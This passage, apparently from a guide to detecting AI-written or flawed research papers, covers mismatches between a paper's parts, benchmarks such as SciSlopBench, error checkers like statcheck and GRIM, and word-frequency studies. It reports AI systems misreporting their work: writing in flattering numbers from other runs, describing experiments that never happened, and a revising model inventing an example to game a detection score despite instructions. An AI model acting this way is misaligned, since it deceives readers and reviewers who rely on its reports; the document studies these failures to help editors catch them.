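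Aaronson based his list on mistakes made by human authors, years before chatbots could write proofs. Its overlap with Bui-Thanh's list therefore suggests that these are signs of a wrong proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They can help a referee decide whether to trust a theorem, but they are poor evidence of AI use.

### A suspicion without an error

Hadari and Koberda describe the opposite case, in which a reader suspected AI but had no complaint about the mathematics. In late September 2026, a journal asked one of them for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. As he read, he began to suspect that AI had generated all of it. A note at the end disclosed that the author had prepared the paper with AI's help, but was too vague to confirm or rule out his suspicion.

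He found the paper unsettling and could not easily say why. He does not object to using AI in mathematical research, he did not feel deceived, and his unease did not come from doubts about whether the results were correct. He thought the author might have had an idea, asked a model to develop it and write it up, and then checked the paper line by line. If so, the paper may well have been sound.

Hadari and Koberda attribute the unease to the fact that readers can no longer presume that anyone who writes a proof has engaged closely with it, even when the proof is correct. They add that this presumption was never entirely safe, because a human author can also produce a paper by mechanical calculation, with little attention to what the result means.

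It is unclear from the account whether the suspicion was right, and the text of the paper could not have settled it. Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one written without AI and the other generated entirely by it. No referee could tell from their notation and arguments which was which. A disclosure of who found the argument, who wrote the text and who checked it would have answered the question, and a conversation in which the author explained the proof might have too.

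## Mismatches between the parts of a paper

A paper can have real references and correct formulas and still contradict itself. The abstract may give one error rate and the results table another, or the conclusion may highlight an experiment that appears nowhere else. Each passage looks fine by itself, so a reader finds the problem only by comparing passages that may be ten pages apart.

Both people and language models can cause such mismatches. Human co-authors write different sections, or rerun an experiment and forget to update the abstract. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites an experiment in which leading models edited long documents many times in succession and corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were severe but sparse, so an author who checked only the latest change could easily miss them.

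### Reading across a paper

A reader can look for mismatches by asking four questions:

- Do the abstract, text and tables give the same numbers?
- Does the method described match the experiment reported?
- Does the argument use the figures and tables?
- Do later sections add anything to earlier ones?

Consider an invented paper about a program that identifies birds from sound recordings. According to its abstract, the authors tested the program on 1,200 recordings from four forests, where it reduced errors by 40% and beat the standard method in every forest. The results section contains this table:

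| Forest | Recordings | Errors, standard method | Errors, new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 60 (20%) | 36 (12%) |
| South | 300 | 54 (18%) | 45 (15%) |
| East | 300 | 66 (22%) | 51 (17%) |
| West | 250 | 40 (16%) | 45 (18%) |
| Total | 1,150 | 220 (19%) | 177 (15%) |

The abstract differs from the table in three places. The table has 1,150 recordings, not 1,200. Errors fell from 220 to 177, a drop of about 20%, not 40%. In the West forest, the new program made more errors than the standard method.

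The missing 50 recordings may have a simple explanation, such as too much background noise, but the paper should have given it. The 40% is the result for the North forest alone, so someone reported the best forest's result as the total. The claim about every forest is false.

Suppose that the methods section also says that the authors tested the program only on forests that were not in its training data, while the results section says that they trained it on a random sample of recordings from all four forests. These are different experiments, and the second is easier because the training data includes each forest's birds and background noise. This is the paper's most serious fault, since a reader can't tell which experiment produced the table. The paper also has a map that the text never mentions and a conclusion that repeats the abstract almost word for word. Those two faults are harmless,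 except that the conclusion repeats the 40%.

Such mismatches don't show who wrote the paper. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey of 400 articles that psychology journals published in 1997 and 1998. In 13% of them, the abstract contained something that the article contradicted or left out.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

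The 40% in the bird paper is a real result attached to the wrong claim. AI agents seem to make this mistake more often than they invent numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by agents working on open research problems. In a sample that people checked, roughly four in five unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) traced one such number in an audit of 75 papers by five automated systems, including their own, ScientistOne. In one paper, The AI Scientist reported a score of 25.39 for a program that had scored 22.79. The higher score came from a variant the system had tested earlier. The step that wrote the paper received results from every stage of the work and tended to use the most flattering ones. A reader could not find this error by comparing the abstract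 with the table if both gave the wrong score.

Other errors were visible in the papers themselves. One paper claimed "sub-millisecond latency" although its results table listed 7.9 milliseconds. Another treated a higher cost as better, which made the worst result look like the best.

The audit also compared each paper's description of its method with the code. The two matched in only 3 of 15 papers from a system called AutoResearchClaw. The part of that system that writes the paper is not given information about how the program works, so it makes up names and descriptions for algorithms from notes about the experiments. ScientistOne's descriptions matched in 14 of 15 papers. The remaining paper described a search guided by a language model, but its code followed fixed rules and never called one. The exact counts are uncertain because language models made these judgements and people checked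 only a sample. The developers of the best-scoring system also ran the audit.

Some papers describe experiments that never took place. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found several cases, even though the system's instructions prohibited nonexistent results. These experiments tended to appear in the supplementary analyses, where reviewers are less likely to notice them than in the main results. A reader without the code can check whether each experiment mentioned in the text has a corresponding table, figure or number. If one doesn't, the authors should be able to supply the data.

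Even when the numbers agree, they may not support the claim. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested an early version of The AI Scientist and found wrong or invented numbers in four of its seven manuscripts. One manuscript based its claim of energy efficiency partly on a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen.

### Software that looks for contradictions

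Samsonau's program, sciwrite-lint, automates many of these comparisons. Simple rules find figures that the text never refers to. A small language model checks whether numbers in the text match the tables, whether the sample size changes between sections without explanation, and whether the promised contributions appear in the paper. The program found 67 of 68 errors that Samsonau planted in real papers, but all of these were broken citations or cross-references, which are the easiest errors to detect. The checks that compare figures with text have not yet been tested on a large scale.

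Figures are a common source of mismatches. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers had pointed out a conflict involving the text, figures, tables or equations in 17.0% of submissions to ICLR 2025. The paper gives copying mistakes and outdated results as typical causes. The researchers also told 21 models that a paper contained an inconsistency and asked them to choose the correct description of it from four options. The models were right only 27.8% to 53.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

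Models do much worse when nobody tells them that anything is wrong. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 31 papers in which human reviewers had found a contradiction. In one paper, a caption said that part of a system took text as its input, but the diagram showed a photograph as the input. The models wrote 1,445 reviews, of which 60.6% mentioned the faulty figure but only 3.3% identified the contradiction. Even 3.3% may be too high, because language models graded the reviews. When two of the researchers checked 19 of the successes, they both confirmed only ten.

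In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues named the faulty figure in the prompt without saying it was faulty, and the success rate rose from 4.3% to 20.4%. A general instruction to look for contradictions did not help. An editor who uses a chatbot for this task should therefore ask it to compare each important figure, one at a time, with the passages about it. Even with the figure named, the models missed about four in five contradictions, so a review that finds none is very weak evidence that the paper is consistent.

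### How SciSlopBench measures connections

The sections of a paper can also be poorly connected without contradicting one another, as with the unused map and the repetitive conclusion in the bird paper. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such faults distinguish AI-generated papers from human ones. Its benchmark, SciSlopBench, pairs each of 390 AI-generated papers with a human-written paper, usually on the same research problem. FARS, a system that runs experiments and writes them up, produced 143 of the AI papers. The other 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI.

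The researchers accepted a paper as human-written if its first preprint appeared in 2024 or earlier, or if a text detector attributed at most 5% of it to AI. Papers from 2023 and 2024 accepted under the date rule could still contain some AI editing.

They scored every paper on six measures, each the share of items with a particular fault. For missing cross-references, the items are the paper's sections and its labelled figures, tables, equations and similar objects. An item has the fault if no other section refers to it. Suppose the bird paper has five sections, one map and one table, and other sections refer only to the table and the methods section. Five of the seven items then have the fault, so the score is 0.71. The results section's discussion of its table does not count, because the table is in that section.

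The combined score averages the measures within each of three groups (structure, argument, and figures and examples) and then averages the groups. The table below shows how often each measure gave the AI paper in a pair the worse score, and how many AI papers it caught with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of human papers. The last column shows the measure's precision at that cut-off if 10% of papers were AI-generated.

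| Measure | What it counts | Pairs judged correctly | AI papers caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cross-references | Sections and labelled objects that no other section refers to | 90.5% | 65% | 59% |
| Clutter in the method diagram | Kinds of content that do not show the method, out of six, such as experimental settings | 80.9% | 36% | 45% |
| Isolated citations | Citing sentences that do not connect the cited work with any other | 79.3% | 44% | 50% |
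| No concrete example | Papers with a results table but no sample input, output or case | 76.4% | 0% | No flags |
| Repetition | Sentences at least half made up of eight-word runs from earlier sections | 72.3% | 47% | 51% |
| Claims before support | Key claims in the introduction whose main support comes later | 58.6% | 16% | 26% |
| Combined score | Average of the three groups | 85.9% | 27% | 38% |
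| Binoculars | Predictability of the wording, as judged by language models | 68.7% | 24% | 35% |

Two AI reviewing programs that read the full papers got at most 68.5% of pairs correct, no better than Binoculars, a text detector included for comparison.

None of the six measures checks whether the paper's numbers agree. Mentioning the map, rewriting the conclusion and adding a sample recording would improve the bird paper's scores, even if the abstract still claimed a 40% reduction.

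### Choosing between two papers and judging one

Judging a pair is easier than judging a single paper because exactly one of the two is AI-generated. A program only has to give that paper the higher score, and guessing would be right half the time. Matching the papers by topic makes little difference. The combined score still ranks about 85% of pairs correctly when one AI paper and one human paper are drawn at random from the benchmark.

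An editor with a single manuscript has nothing to compare it with, so needs a cut-off score. To avoid accusing many human authors, the editor has to set the cut-off above the scores of nearly all human papers, but most AI papers also score below it. This is why the combined score is correct for 85.9% of pairs, but a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of human papers catches only 27% of AI papers.

In a pool of 1,000 papers, 100 of them AI-generated, the combined score would flag about 27 AI papers and 45 human ones, so 38% of its flags would be correct. Binoculars would flag 24 AI papers and 45 human ones, so 35% of its flags would be correct. The combined score's large advantage over Binoculars in pairs almost disappears in this pool. Missing cross-references alone would do better, with 65 of 110 flags correct (59%), but the other 45 flagged papers would still be human-written.

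The six measures together do worse than the best one alone because the combined score gives weight to weak measures. The measure for concrete examples is especially unhelpful here because a paper scores either 0 or 1. It catches no AI papers at the 5% limit, which implies that more than 5% of the human papers also lack an example. A missing example usually adds a sixth to a paper's combined score, which probably pushes some human papers above many AI ones.

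### Whether the measures detect AI or weak papers

All the human papers in SciSlopBench had passed peer review at leading conferences or journals, but Agents4Science rejected 199 of its 247 submissions. The benchmark therefore largely compares accepted human papers with rejected AI papers, so a detector that measured only quality could score well on it.

Oh and colleagues also found that their score tracks the quality of human-written papers. They applied it to 1,177 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and converted each score into a probability that the paper was AI-generated. The average probability was 26% for papers that reviewers rated 2 out of 10 and 12% for papers rated 9. In all nine years, rejected papers tended to get higher probabilities than accepted ones. Most of those years precede ChatGPT, so AI writing cannot explain the whole pattern.

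They reasonably present this as evidence that the measures capture real weaknesses, but it also means the measures may wrongly flag weak human papers more often than strong ones. The 5% false positive rate applies to papers good enough for a leading venue, while an editor sees every submission. If 10% of submissions were AI papers, and missing cross-references wrongly flagged 15% of human submissions (an invented figure) while still catching 65% of AI papers, precision would fall from 59% to 32%. A fairer test would compare AI papers with rejected human papers on the same subjects.

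The file formats may also have affected the result. The researchers read the human papers from their LaTeX source, the file used to produce the PDF, in which commands mark every cross-reference. They had suitable source files for only 18 of the Agents4Science papers and reconstructed the other 229 from PDFs. If the reconstruction missed some cross-references, the AI papers would look worse on the measure that best separates the two groups. In the 18 papers available in both formats, the reconstruction recovered nearly all the section headings, but that does not show how many cross-references it missed.

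### Lowering the score without repairing the paper

The measures would also lose value if authors used them as a revision checklist. Oh and colleagues had a Claude model revise the AI papers over three rounds. With only a general instruction to improve the paper, it left most of the faults in place. When they gave it definitions of the faults and their locations, three of the six scores fell below the human average, but many of the changes made the papers worse:

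- To remove one repeated sentence, the model deleted four citations along with it, so the paper no longer credited the earlier work.
- To add cross-references, it filled a conclusion with mentions of three sections, three tables and two figures. Most of them only told readers where to look and did not connect the evidence to a claim.
- To supply a missing example, it invented one about a falling rubber ball, including the model responses. Nothing like it appeared in the manuscript or the experiment's files, and the instructions had forbidden fabrication.

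The last change is the most harmful because it replaced an omission with false evidence. The paper's score for missing examples improved from 1 to 0, the best possible score.

Oh and colleagues then had a second model check each change against the original manuscript, the code and the experiment's results, and reverse any that these sources did not support. The revising model now added only one cross-reference to the conclusion, to a table that supported the sentence's claim. Where no example existed, the revised paper stated that there was none. Across the six measures, the remaining distance from the human averages was 63% smaller than with the best general revision.

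These honest repairs also make an AI paper harder to recognise, so an editor can't conclude from good cross-references that a person wrote it. Judging by the rubber-ball example, asking the authors where an example came from is a more useful check.

### Inconsistent paragraphs before and after ChatGPT

If AI writing causes inconsistencies, they should have become more common after ChatGPT's release. In *Quantifying Contextual Hallucinations in NLP Research Papers*, Hossain, Mokarrama and Alhoori tested this on 1,994 papers from ACL proceedings between 2020 and 2024. They used five versions of two language models to judge whether each paragraph was coherent and fitted the paper's abstract, and took the majority verdict, which matched human judgement in 85 of 100 test cases. Papers with at least one inconsistent paragraph became more common, with a notable jump between 2022 and 2023.

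Longer papers could explain part of the increase. The data contain about 16 paragraphs per paper for 2020 to 2022 and 21 for 2023 and 2024. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of paragraphs at random, 56% of papers with 16 paragraphs would have at least one flag, compared with 66% of papers with 21. However, the researchers also graded papers by their share of inconsistent paragraphs, and this measure rose too.

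The training data suggest another explanation. Some of the models were trained on paragraphs made inconsistent by inserting irrelevant sentences that a language model had written. These models may have partly learned to recognise machine-written sentences, and would then flag more paragraphs after 2022 even if AI-edited papers were perfectly consistent.

Hossain and colleagues next used three other language models to judge whether AI had written the inconsistent paragraphs from 2023 and 2024, based on features such as predictable wording and a lack of personal voice. The share of inconsistent papers attributed to AI fell from 86.22% in 2023 to 75.82% in 2024. The researchers suggest that AI errors may have become harder to distinguish from human ones.

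Both percentages are hard to believe. The analysis that Rock-Torcivia cites found signs of AI use in at most 22% of computer science papers, so inconsistent papers would have to be very unusual to reach 86%. People who applied the same criteria as the models agreed with their labels in 82 of 100 cases, but this agreement does not show whether the criteria identify AI writing. Hossain and colleagues do not report running the models on inconsistent paragraphs from before ChatGPT. If the models also attributed most of those to AI, the percentages for 2023 and 2024 would be very weak evidence of AI use.

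### Signs of an AI-generated survey

Survey papers, which summarise other research, have no experiment to compare with the text. A reader can instead compare a survey with other surveys of the same subject. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, propose several signs that AI generated a survey:

- The outline lists topics or papers in no clear order.
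- The survey divides up its field in the same way as an earlier survey or a Wikipedia article.
- It omits influential work and cites obscure or irrelevant papers.
- It repeats stock phrases and makes the same points as other recent surveys.
- It shares an unusually large part of its reference list with surveys by other authors.
- Its authors publish many surveys in a short time, often on unrelated subjects.

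They measured some of these signs in computer science preprints. Surveys on similar topics shared less than 40% of their references before 2022 and more than 60% afterwards, while two arbitrary surveys shared less than 1%. They also counted authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators, and found more of them each year.

The samples for citation overlap were small (one analysis used only ten surveys), and Lin and colleagues call the overlap "not definitive proof". The overlap could also have increased because more people were writing about the same new subjects. Lin and colleagues mention more than five surveys of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software, within about a month. Independent authors writing about such a new subject would have few papers to choose from, so they would cite many of the same ones.

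They don't report how often these signs appear in surveys known to be human-written either, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from their results. Human authors also borrow outlines and write surveys that add little. An editor can learn more from the details of the overlap. Two surveys that both cite a field's ten best-known papers may be independent. If both cite the same obscure, irrelevant reference with the same wrong year, that suggests a common source, as other copied errors do, though not necessarily a chatbot.

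## How often human authors make the same errors

A mistake in a paper is evidence of AI writing only if mistakes are more common in AI-written papers than in human-written ones. People also make many mistakes. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are finding faults in decades-old papers.

### Mistakes in machine-learning papers

Bianchi and colleagues built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR, a machine-learning journal. They limited it to mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, a faulty calculation or a table that contradicts the text. One GPT-5 reviewer listed possible mistakes in a paper. A second removed apparent false alarms and marked any mistake that might change a result or mislead a reader as potentially substantive.

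To test the checker, the researchers examined by hand all 316 flags in 60 papers that each had at least one potentially substantive flag. They found that 263 of the flags were real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

| Venue | Mistakes per paper, earliest year | Mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake, all years |
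|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

Most of the mistakes were minor, and just over half involved mathematics. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across all 2,500 papers. If 83.2% of flags are right and the checker finds 60% of mistakes, the true average is closer to 6.5. This estimate is rough because natural mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

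### Why the number has risen

The counts rose as many authors began using chatbots, but the study did not record who used one. Other changes could also have raised the counts.

Longer papers may partly explain the rise in mistakes found. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file in 2024, which gave the checker more pages to search. When Bianchi and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, the number of mistakes still rose, so appendices cannot be the whole explanation. Those ten pages may still contain more equations and tables than they used to.

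Submissions to ICLR grew about nineteenfold between 2018 and 2026, so authors may also have rushed to meet deadlines, and overworked reviewers may have missed more errors. The checker could also be more accurate on papers from some years than others, and the researchers did not report its precision by year.

AI may well have contributed to the mistakes, but it cannot account for most of them. ICLR papers already averaged 4.1 mistakes in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. Even if AI caused the entire increase since then, the 2018 average would still be about four fifths of the 2025 figure. Measuring AI's share would require comparing papers written with and without AI that are of similar length and from the same conference and year.

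### Recomputing a p-value

Psychologists were measuring errors in papers automatically well before ChatGPT. Many psychology papers report p-values, which give the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below .05. Authors usually print the p-value beside the numbers that determine it, so anyone can recompute it.

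A program called statcheck does this automatically. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in psychology's standard format, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, give the example "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001". F measures how far groups differ relative to the variation within them, and the numbers in brackets depend on how many groups and people there were. When the first of these numbers is 2 and the second is d, the p-value has a simple formula:

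p = (1 + 2F/d)^(−d/2) = (1 + 2 × 1.203/56)^(−28) ≈ .31

The recomputed value is far above .05, so the result is not significant. The program flags this as a gross inconsistency, meaning one that changes the statistical conclusion. In this example, the author had misplaced a decimal point. The correct F was 12.03, which gives a p-value of about .00005. The program can detect that the numbers conflict but not which one is wrong.

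The program also has to allow for rounding. For the t-test result "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", the recomputed p-value is .055. But 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives .0498, so the program accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on eight psychology journals and found 258,105 readable results in 16,695 articles. Of these articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). Human errors therefore tended to favor the authors, much as the AI agents tended to report their most flattering results.

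Longer papers have more chances to contain an error because they tend to report more results. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, only 9.0% of the p-values in an average article were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates of the eight journals. Yet it had the highest share of articles with at least one inconsistency, 57.6%, because its articles reported about 23 results each.

The program also makes mistakes. In a comparison with 49 articles that people had checked by hand, it flagged 7.2% of the results it could read, while the people had found errors in 4.3% of the results they checked. Much of the difference came from results printed as "p = .000", which the people had accepted. The program counts these as errors because a p-value cannot be exactly zero. It also failed to recognise p-values that authors had correctly adjusted for running several tests, and it misses errors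 in most tables because it cannot read them.

### Testing whether an average is possible

In 2016, Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced an even simpler check called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

Suppose 25 people answer a question with whole numbers, and a paper reports an average of 3.46. The total of their answers must also be a whole number, but a total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48. Either the reported average or the number of people is therefore wrong.

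With 25 people, only a quarter of two-decimal averages are possible, so the test would catch about three quarters of averages typed at random. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test catches nothing. The same happens with 25 people if each person's score is the average of four questions.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71. Of those, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received data for nine, and found at least one reporting error in each of those nine.

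An average that looks impossible can have a harmless cause. If one of the 25 people skipped the question and the other 24 answers add up to 83, the average is 3.46. The paper should have reported the missing answer, but the average is right.

### The likelihood ratio of an error

These rates limit how strongly an error can indicate that AI wrote a paper. An error's likelihood ratio is highest if every AI-written paper contains it, and then equals 1 divided by the share of human-written papers that contain it. The table gives this maximum for each kind of error, assuming that humans wrote the papers in each study.

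| Error | Papers with at least one | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any mistake flagged by the GPT-5 checker | 99.2% | 1.01 |
| Impossible average (GRIM) | 51% | 2.0 |
| Inconsistent p-value (statcheck) | 49.6% | 2.0 |
| Potentially substantive mistake, ICLR papers | 23.8% | 4.2 |
| Gross inconsistency in a p-value | 12.9% | 7.8 |

The first figure includes false alarms and papers written after ChatGPT's release, but removing them makes little difference. ICLR papers from 2018 averaged 4.1 flags each, of which about 3.4 were probably real mistakes. If those mistakes were scattered at random, 97% of the papers would contain at least one. If AI-written papers had twice as many mistakes, 99.9% of them would contain at least one. Finding at least one mistake would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.03, which would raise a 10% probability of AI writing to 10.3%.

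The higher figures in the table are the maximum possible ratios, not estimates. The ratio for gross inconsistencies would reach 7.8 only if every AI-written paper contained one. If AI-written papers contained them twice as often as human-written ones, the ratio would be 2. It could even be below 1, because an AI system that copies results directly from its code into the text can't mistype a decimal point. None of these studies tested papers known to be AI-written, so the real ratios are unknown.

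### Mistakes no specialist should make

Some mistakes are rare enough among experts to be better evidence of AI use. In the benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, graders found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of the models' solutions. If 1% of specialists' papers contained one, the likelihood ratio would be about 10, but if 5% did, it would be only 2. The human rate is unknown, but papers from before ChatGPT suggest it is not negligible.

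Bianchi and colleagues describe an ICLR 2021 paper that gave the derivative of log(1 + e^(−μ)), a standard formula for measuring a classifier's errors, as −μ/(1 + e^μ). The correct derivative is −1/(1 + e^μ). The mistake is easy to find by setting μ to 0, where the correct value is −1/2 and the paper's formula gives 0. An ICLR 2018 paper put the size of a well-known dataset at 30 million pairs of items, about 100 times its actual size. In an ICLR 2020 paper, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

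Human authors can make such errors for ordinary reasons. An author may have mistyped a formula that was correct in the code, or an expert in experiments may have written the theory section. A junior author may also have written a passage that the senior authors never read, which is the same failure to check as including a chatbot's answer without reading it.

### Many unrelated mistakes in one paper

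The number of mistakes in a paper can be more informative than whether it has any. Suppose, using invented figures, that mistakes occur at random and average four in human-written papers and eight in AI-written ones. An AI-written paper would then be about 75 times as likely as a human-written one to have exactly 12 mistakes.

That figure assumes that all human authors are equally careful. If one in ten is in a hurry and averages eight mistakes, as the AI does, the likelihood ratio for a paper with 12 mistakes drops from 75 to about 9. More mistakes cannot raise it above 10, because a tenth of human authors make as many on average as the AI does.

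A high error count can also result from a long appendix or a single cause. If a paper reports 25 participants when there were 24, that one mistake may make most of the averages in its tables fail the GRIM test. An editor should group errors with a likely common cause before counting them.

### The same odd mistake in unconnected papers

Jennifer Byrne searches genetics papers for errors in gene sequences, the strings of letters that identify stretches of DNA. In Retraction Watch's *Sequence errors are ‘canaries in a coal mine’ in genetics studies* (2025), she points out that a question has one right answer and unlimited wrong ones. The human genome has 3 billion letter pairs, so two teams are very unlikely to pick the same wrong sequence independently.

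Heathers applied the same reasoning to about 200 papers he found on Google Scholar. Rock-Torcivia reports that, besides the garbled "Kolmogorovor information complexity", the shared errors included "after adjusted by common confounding factors" and, in multiple papers, the odd "5 mL gel-containing biochemistry tubes". All the papers Heathers flagged were about patient data, so false results could affect medical treatment.

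Some of these phrases are stronger evidence of a common source than others. Many people writing in a second language could independently produce "after adjusted by". The description of the tubes might come from a hospital laboratory's standard instructions, which its researchers could legitimately copy. "Kolmogorovor" is much harder to explain as a coincidence, especially in a paper that also contains one of the other phrases.

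Heathers suspects a paper mill. Science Integrity Digest (2024), a blog by the image-fraud investigator Elisabeth Bik, describes paper mills that write from templates, which can give a whole set of papers the same typo or wrong gene sequence. These mills used templates before ChatGPT. In July 2022, Byrne told a US House hearing that nearly 6% of 12,000 screened cancer papers had errors that could indicate a paper mill, according to The Conversation's *Bogus scientific papers are enriching fraudsters and slowing lifesaving medical research*.

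Images can spread in the same way. Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026) reports that images from a 2019 study of diabetic rats appear in 23 unrelated papers. The journal has retracted the study, which was published three years before ChatGPT was released.

Innocent copying can also spread a mistake, as probably happened with the imaginary compound Cr2Gr2Te6. Laboratories often reuse their own methods paragraphs, for example.

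An editor can narrow down where an error came from by finding the earliest paper that contains it, as others did with "vegetative electron microscopy", and comparing the surrounding text. A shared methods paragraph may come from a legitimate template. Identical patient results under different authors' names are far more serious, unless the authors openly used the same dataset.

### A test with 100 planted errors

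AI programs can now do much of this checking, but they miss some errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. Some errors were made by altering a passage and others by deleting one, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measurement.

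The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors, so an editor who wants a second opinion would do better with a different model. Another team ran a similar test on papers in eight other subjects, and its best system found 71.6% of the errors.

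All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader cannot rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the favorable ones. Editors therefore still need to check papers for missing information.

Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better. An AI judge decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

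The test also did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. The other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, or they may have been wrong. If each of those errors accounted for one comment, the precision could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Without extra reasoning, the same model made more comments (704) but caught fewer errors (66).

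### Errors that are not there

Error-finding programs sometimes report errors that aren't in the paper because they misread the page. In one paper that Bianchi and colleagues examined, a bound shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The PDF-to-text software dropped the square root, leaving 1/n, and the checker reported an error that existed only in the converted text. In another paper, the checker misread the indentation of pseudocode and attached an "else" to the wrong condition.

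Unusual notation can cause false alarms too. One paper clearly defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the checker flagged this as impossible, probably because other papers use Z for something else. An author who uses unconventional notation could therefore seem careless even when the mathematics is correct.

Models can also misunderstand the research itself. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a benchmark from May 2025, found that even the strongest models of the time made mistakes resembling students' misconceptions. The models rarely found the same errors again over eight runs. Litvak reports that models point out errors that don't exist and that users have to argue with them to get these withdrawn.

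False alarm rates vary between programs. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports a rate of around 10% for the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort that uses language models to find errors in papers. Bianchi and colleagues found that 53 of their 316 flags, about 17%, were false alarms.

Even that fairly low rate would lead to many accusations against sound papers. The 53 false alarms came from 60 papers, about 0.9 per paper. If false alarms occurred at random and were just as common in papers without mistakes, about 59% of those papers would receive at least one. Before asking an author to explain a reported error, an editor should therefore find it in the original PDF and redo the calculation or read the author's definition.

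## Word choice and style as signs of AI writing

Language models use certain words and constructions more often than people do, and the difference is easy to see across a million papers. Judging a single paper this way is much harder, because people used the same words before ChatGPT and an author may have used AI on only one paragraph.

### Counting excess words

Researchers often estimate the deaths caused by a pandemic by subtracting the number expected in normal years from the number that occurred. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. Using 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word.

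To estimate how common a word would have been in 2024 without ChatGPT, they extended its 2021–2022 trend by two years. If a word had been declining, they assumed it would stay at its 2022 level. They ignored 2023 because AI might already have affected word use that year.

Suppose a word appeared in 30% of abstracts in 2021 and 31% in 2022 (invented figures). At that rate of growth, it would be expected in 33% of abstracts in 2024. If it actually appeared in 38%, the excess is five percentage points, and a language model probably processed at least 5% of all abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because the excess leaves out AI-edited abstracts that lack the word or would have contained it anyway.

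The real excess for "potential" was 5.2 points. Rarer words grew by larger factors, with "delves" 28 times as common as expected and "underscores" almost 14 times. New research subjects can't explain this. In earlier years, the words that suddenly became common were mostly nouns tied to a subject, such as "ebola" and "coronavirus". In 2024, the words that did so included 379 style words that would fit any subject, and 80% of these were verbs or adjectives.

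Combining words raises the lower bound on the share of abstracts that went through a language model. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", the excess was 13.4 points. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had gone through a language model.

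### From a lower bound to an estimate

Estimating the full share also requires knowing how often a word appears in AI-edited text. Let h be the share of human-written abstracts that contain the word, m the share of AI-edited ones, and q the share of all abstracts. If a is the share of abstracts that are AI-edited, then:

q = (1 − a) × h + a × m

a = (q − h) / (m − h)

Weixin Liang and colleagues use this kind of mixture model and measure m by generating AI text themselves. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, measuring human word use in abstracts from before 2023 and AI word use in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts. If a word appears in 2% of the originals, 12% of the rewrites and 4% of new abstracts (invented figures), then a is (4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 20%. In practice, researchers use many words at once and find the value of a that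 best fits all of them.

A mixture study's estimate depends on which model and instructions the researchers choose. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two such studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%.

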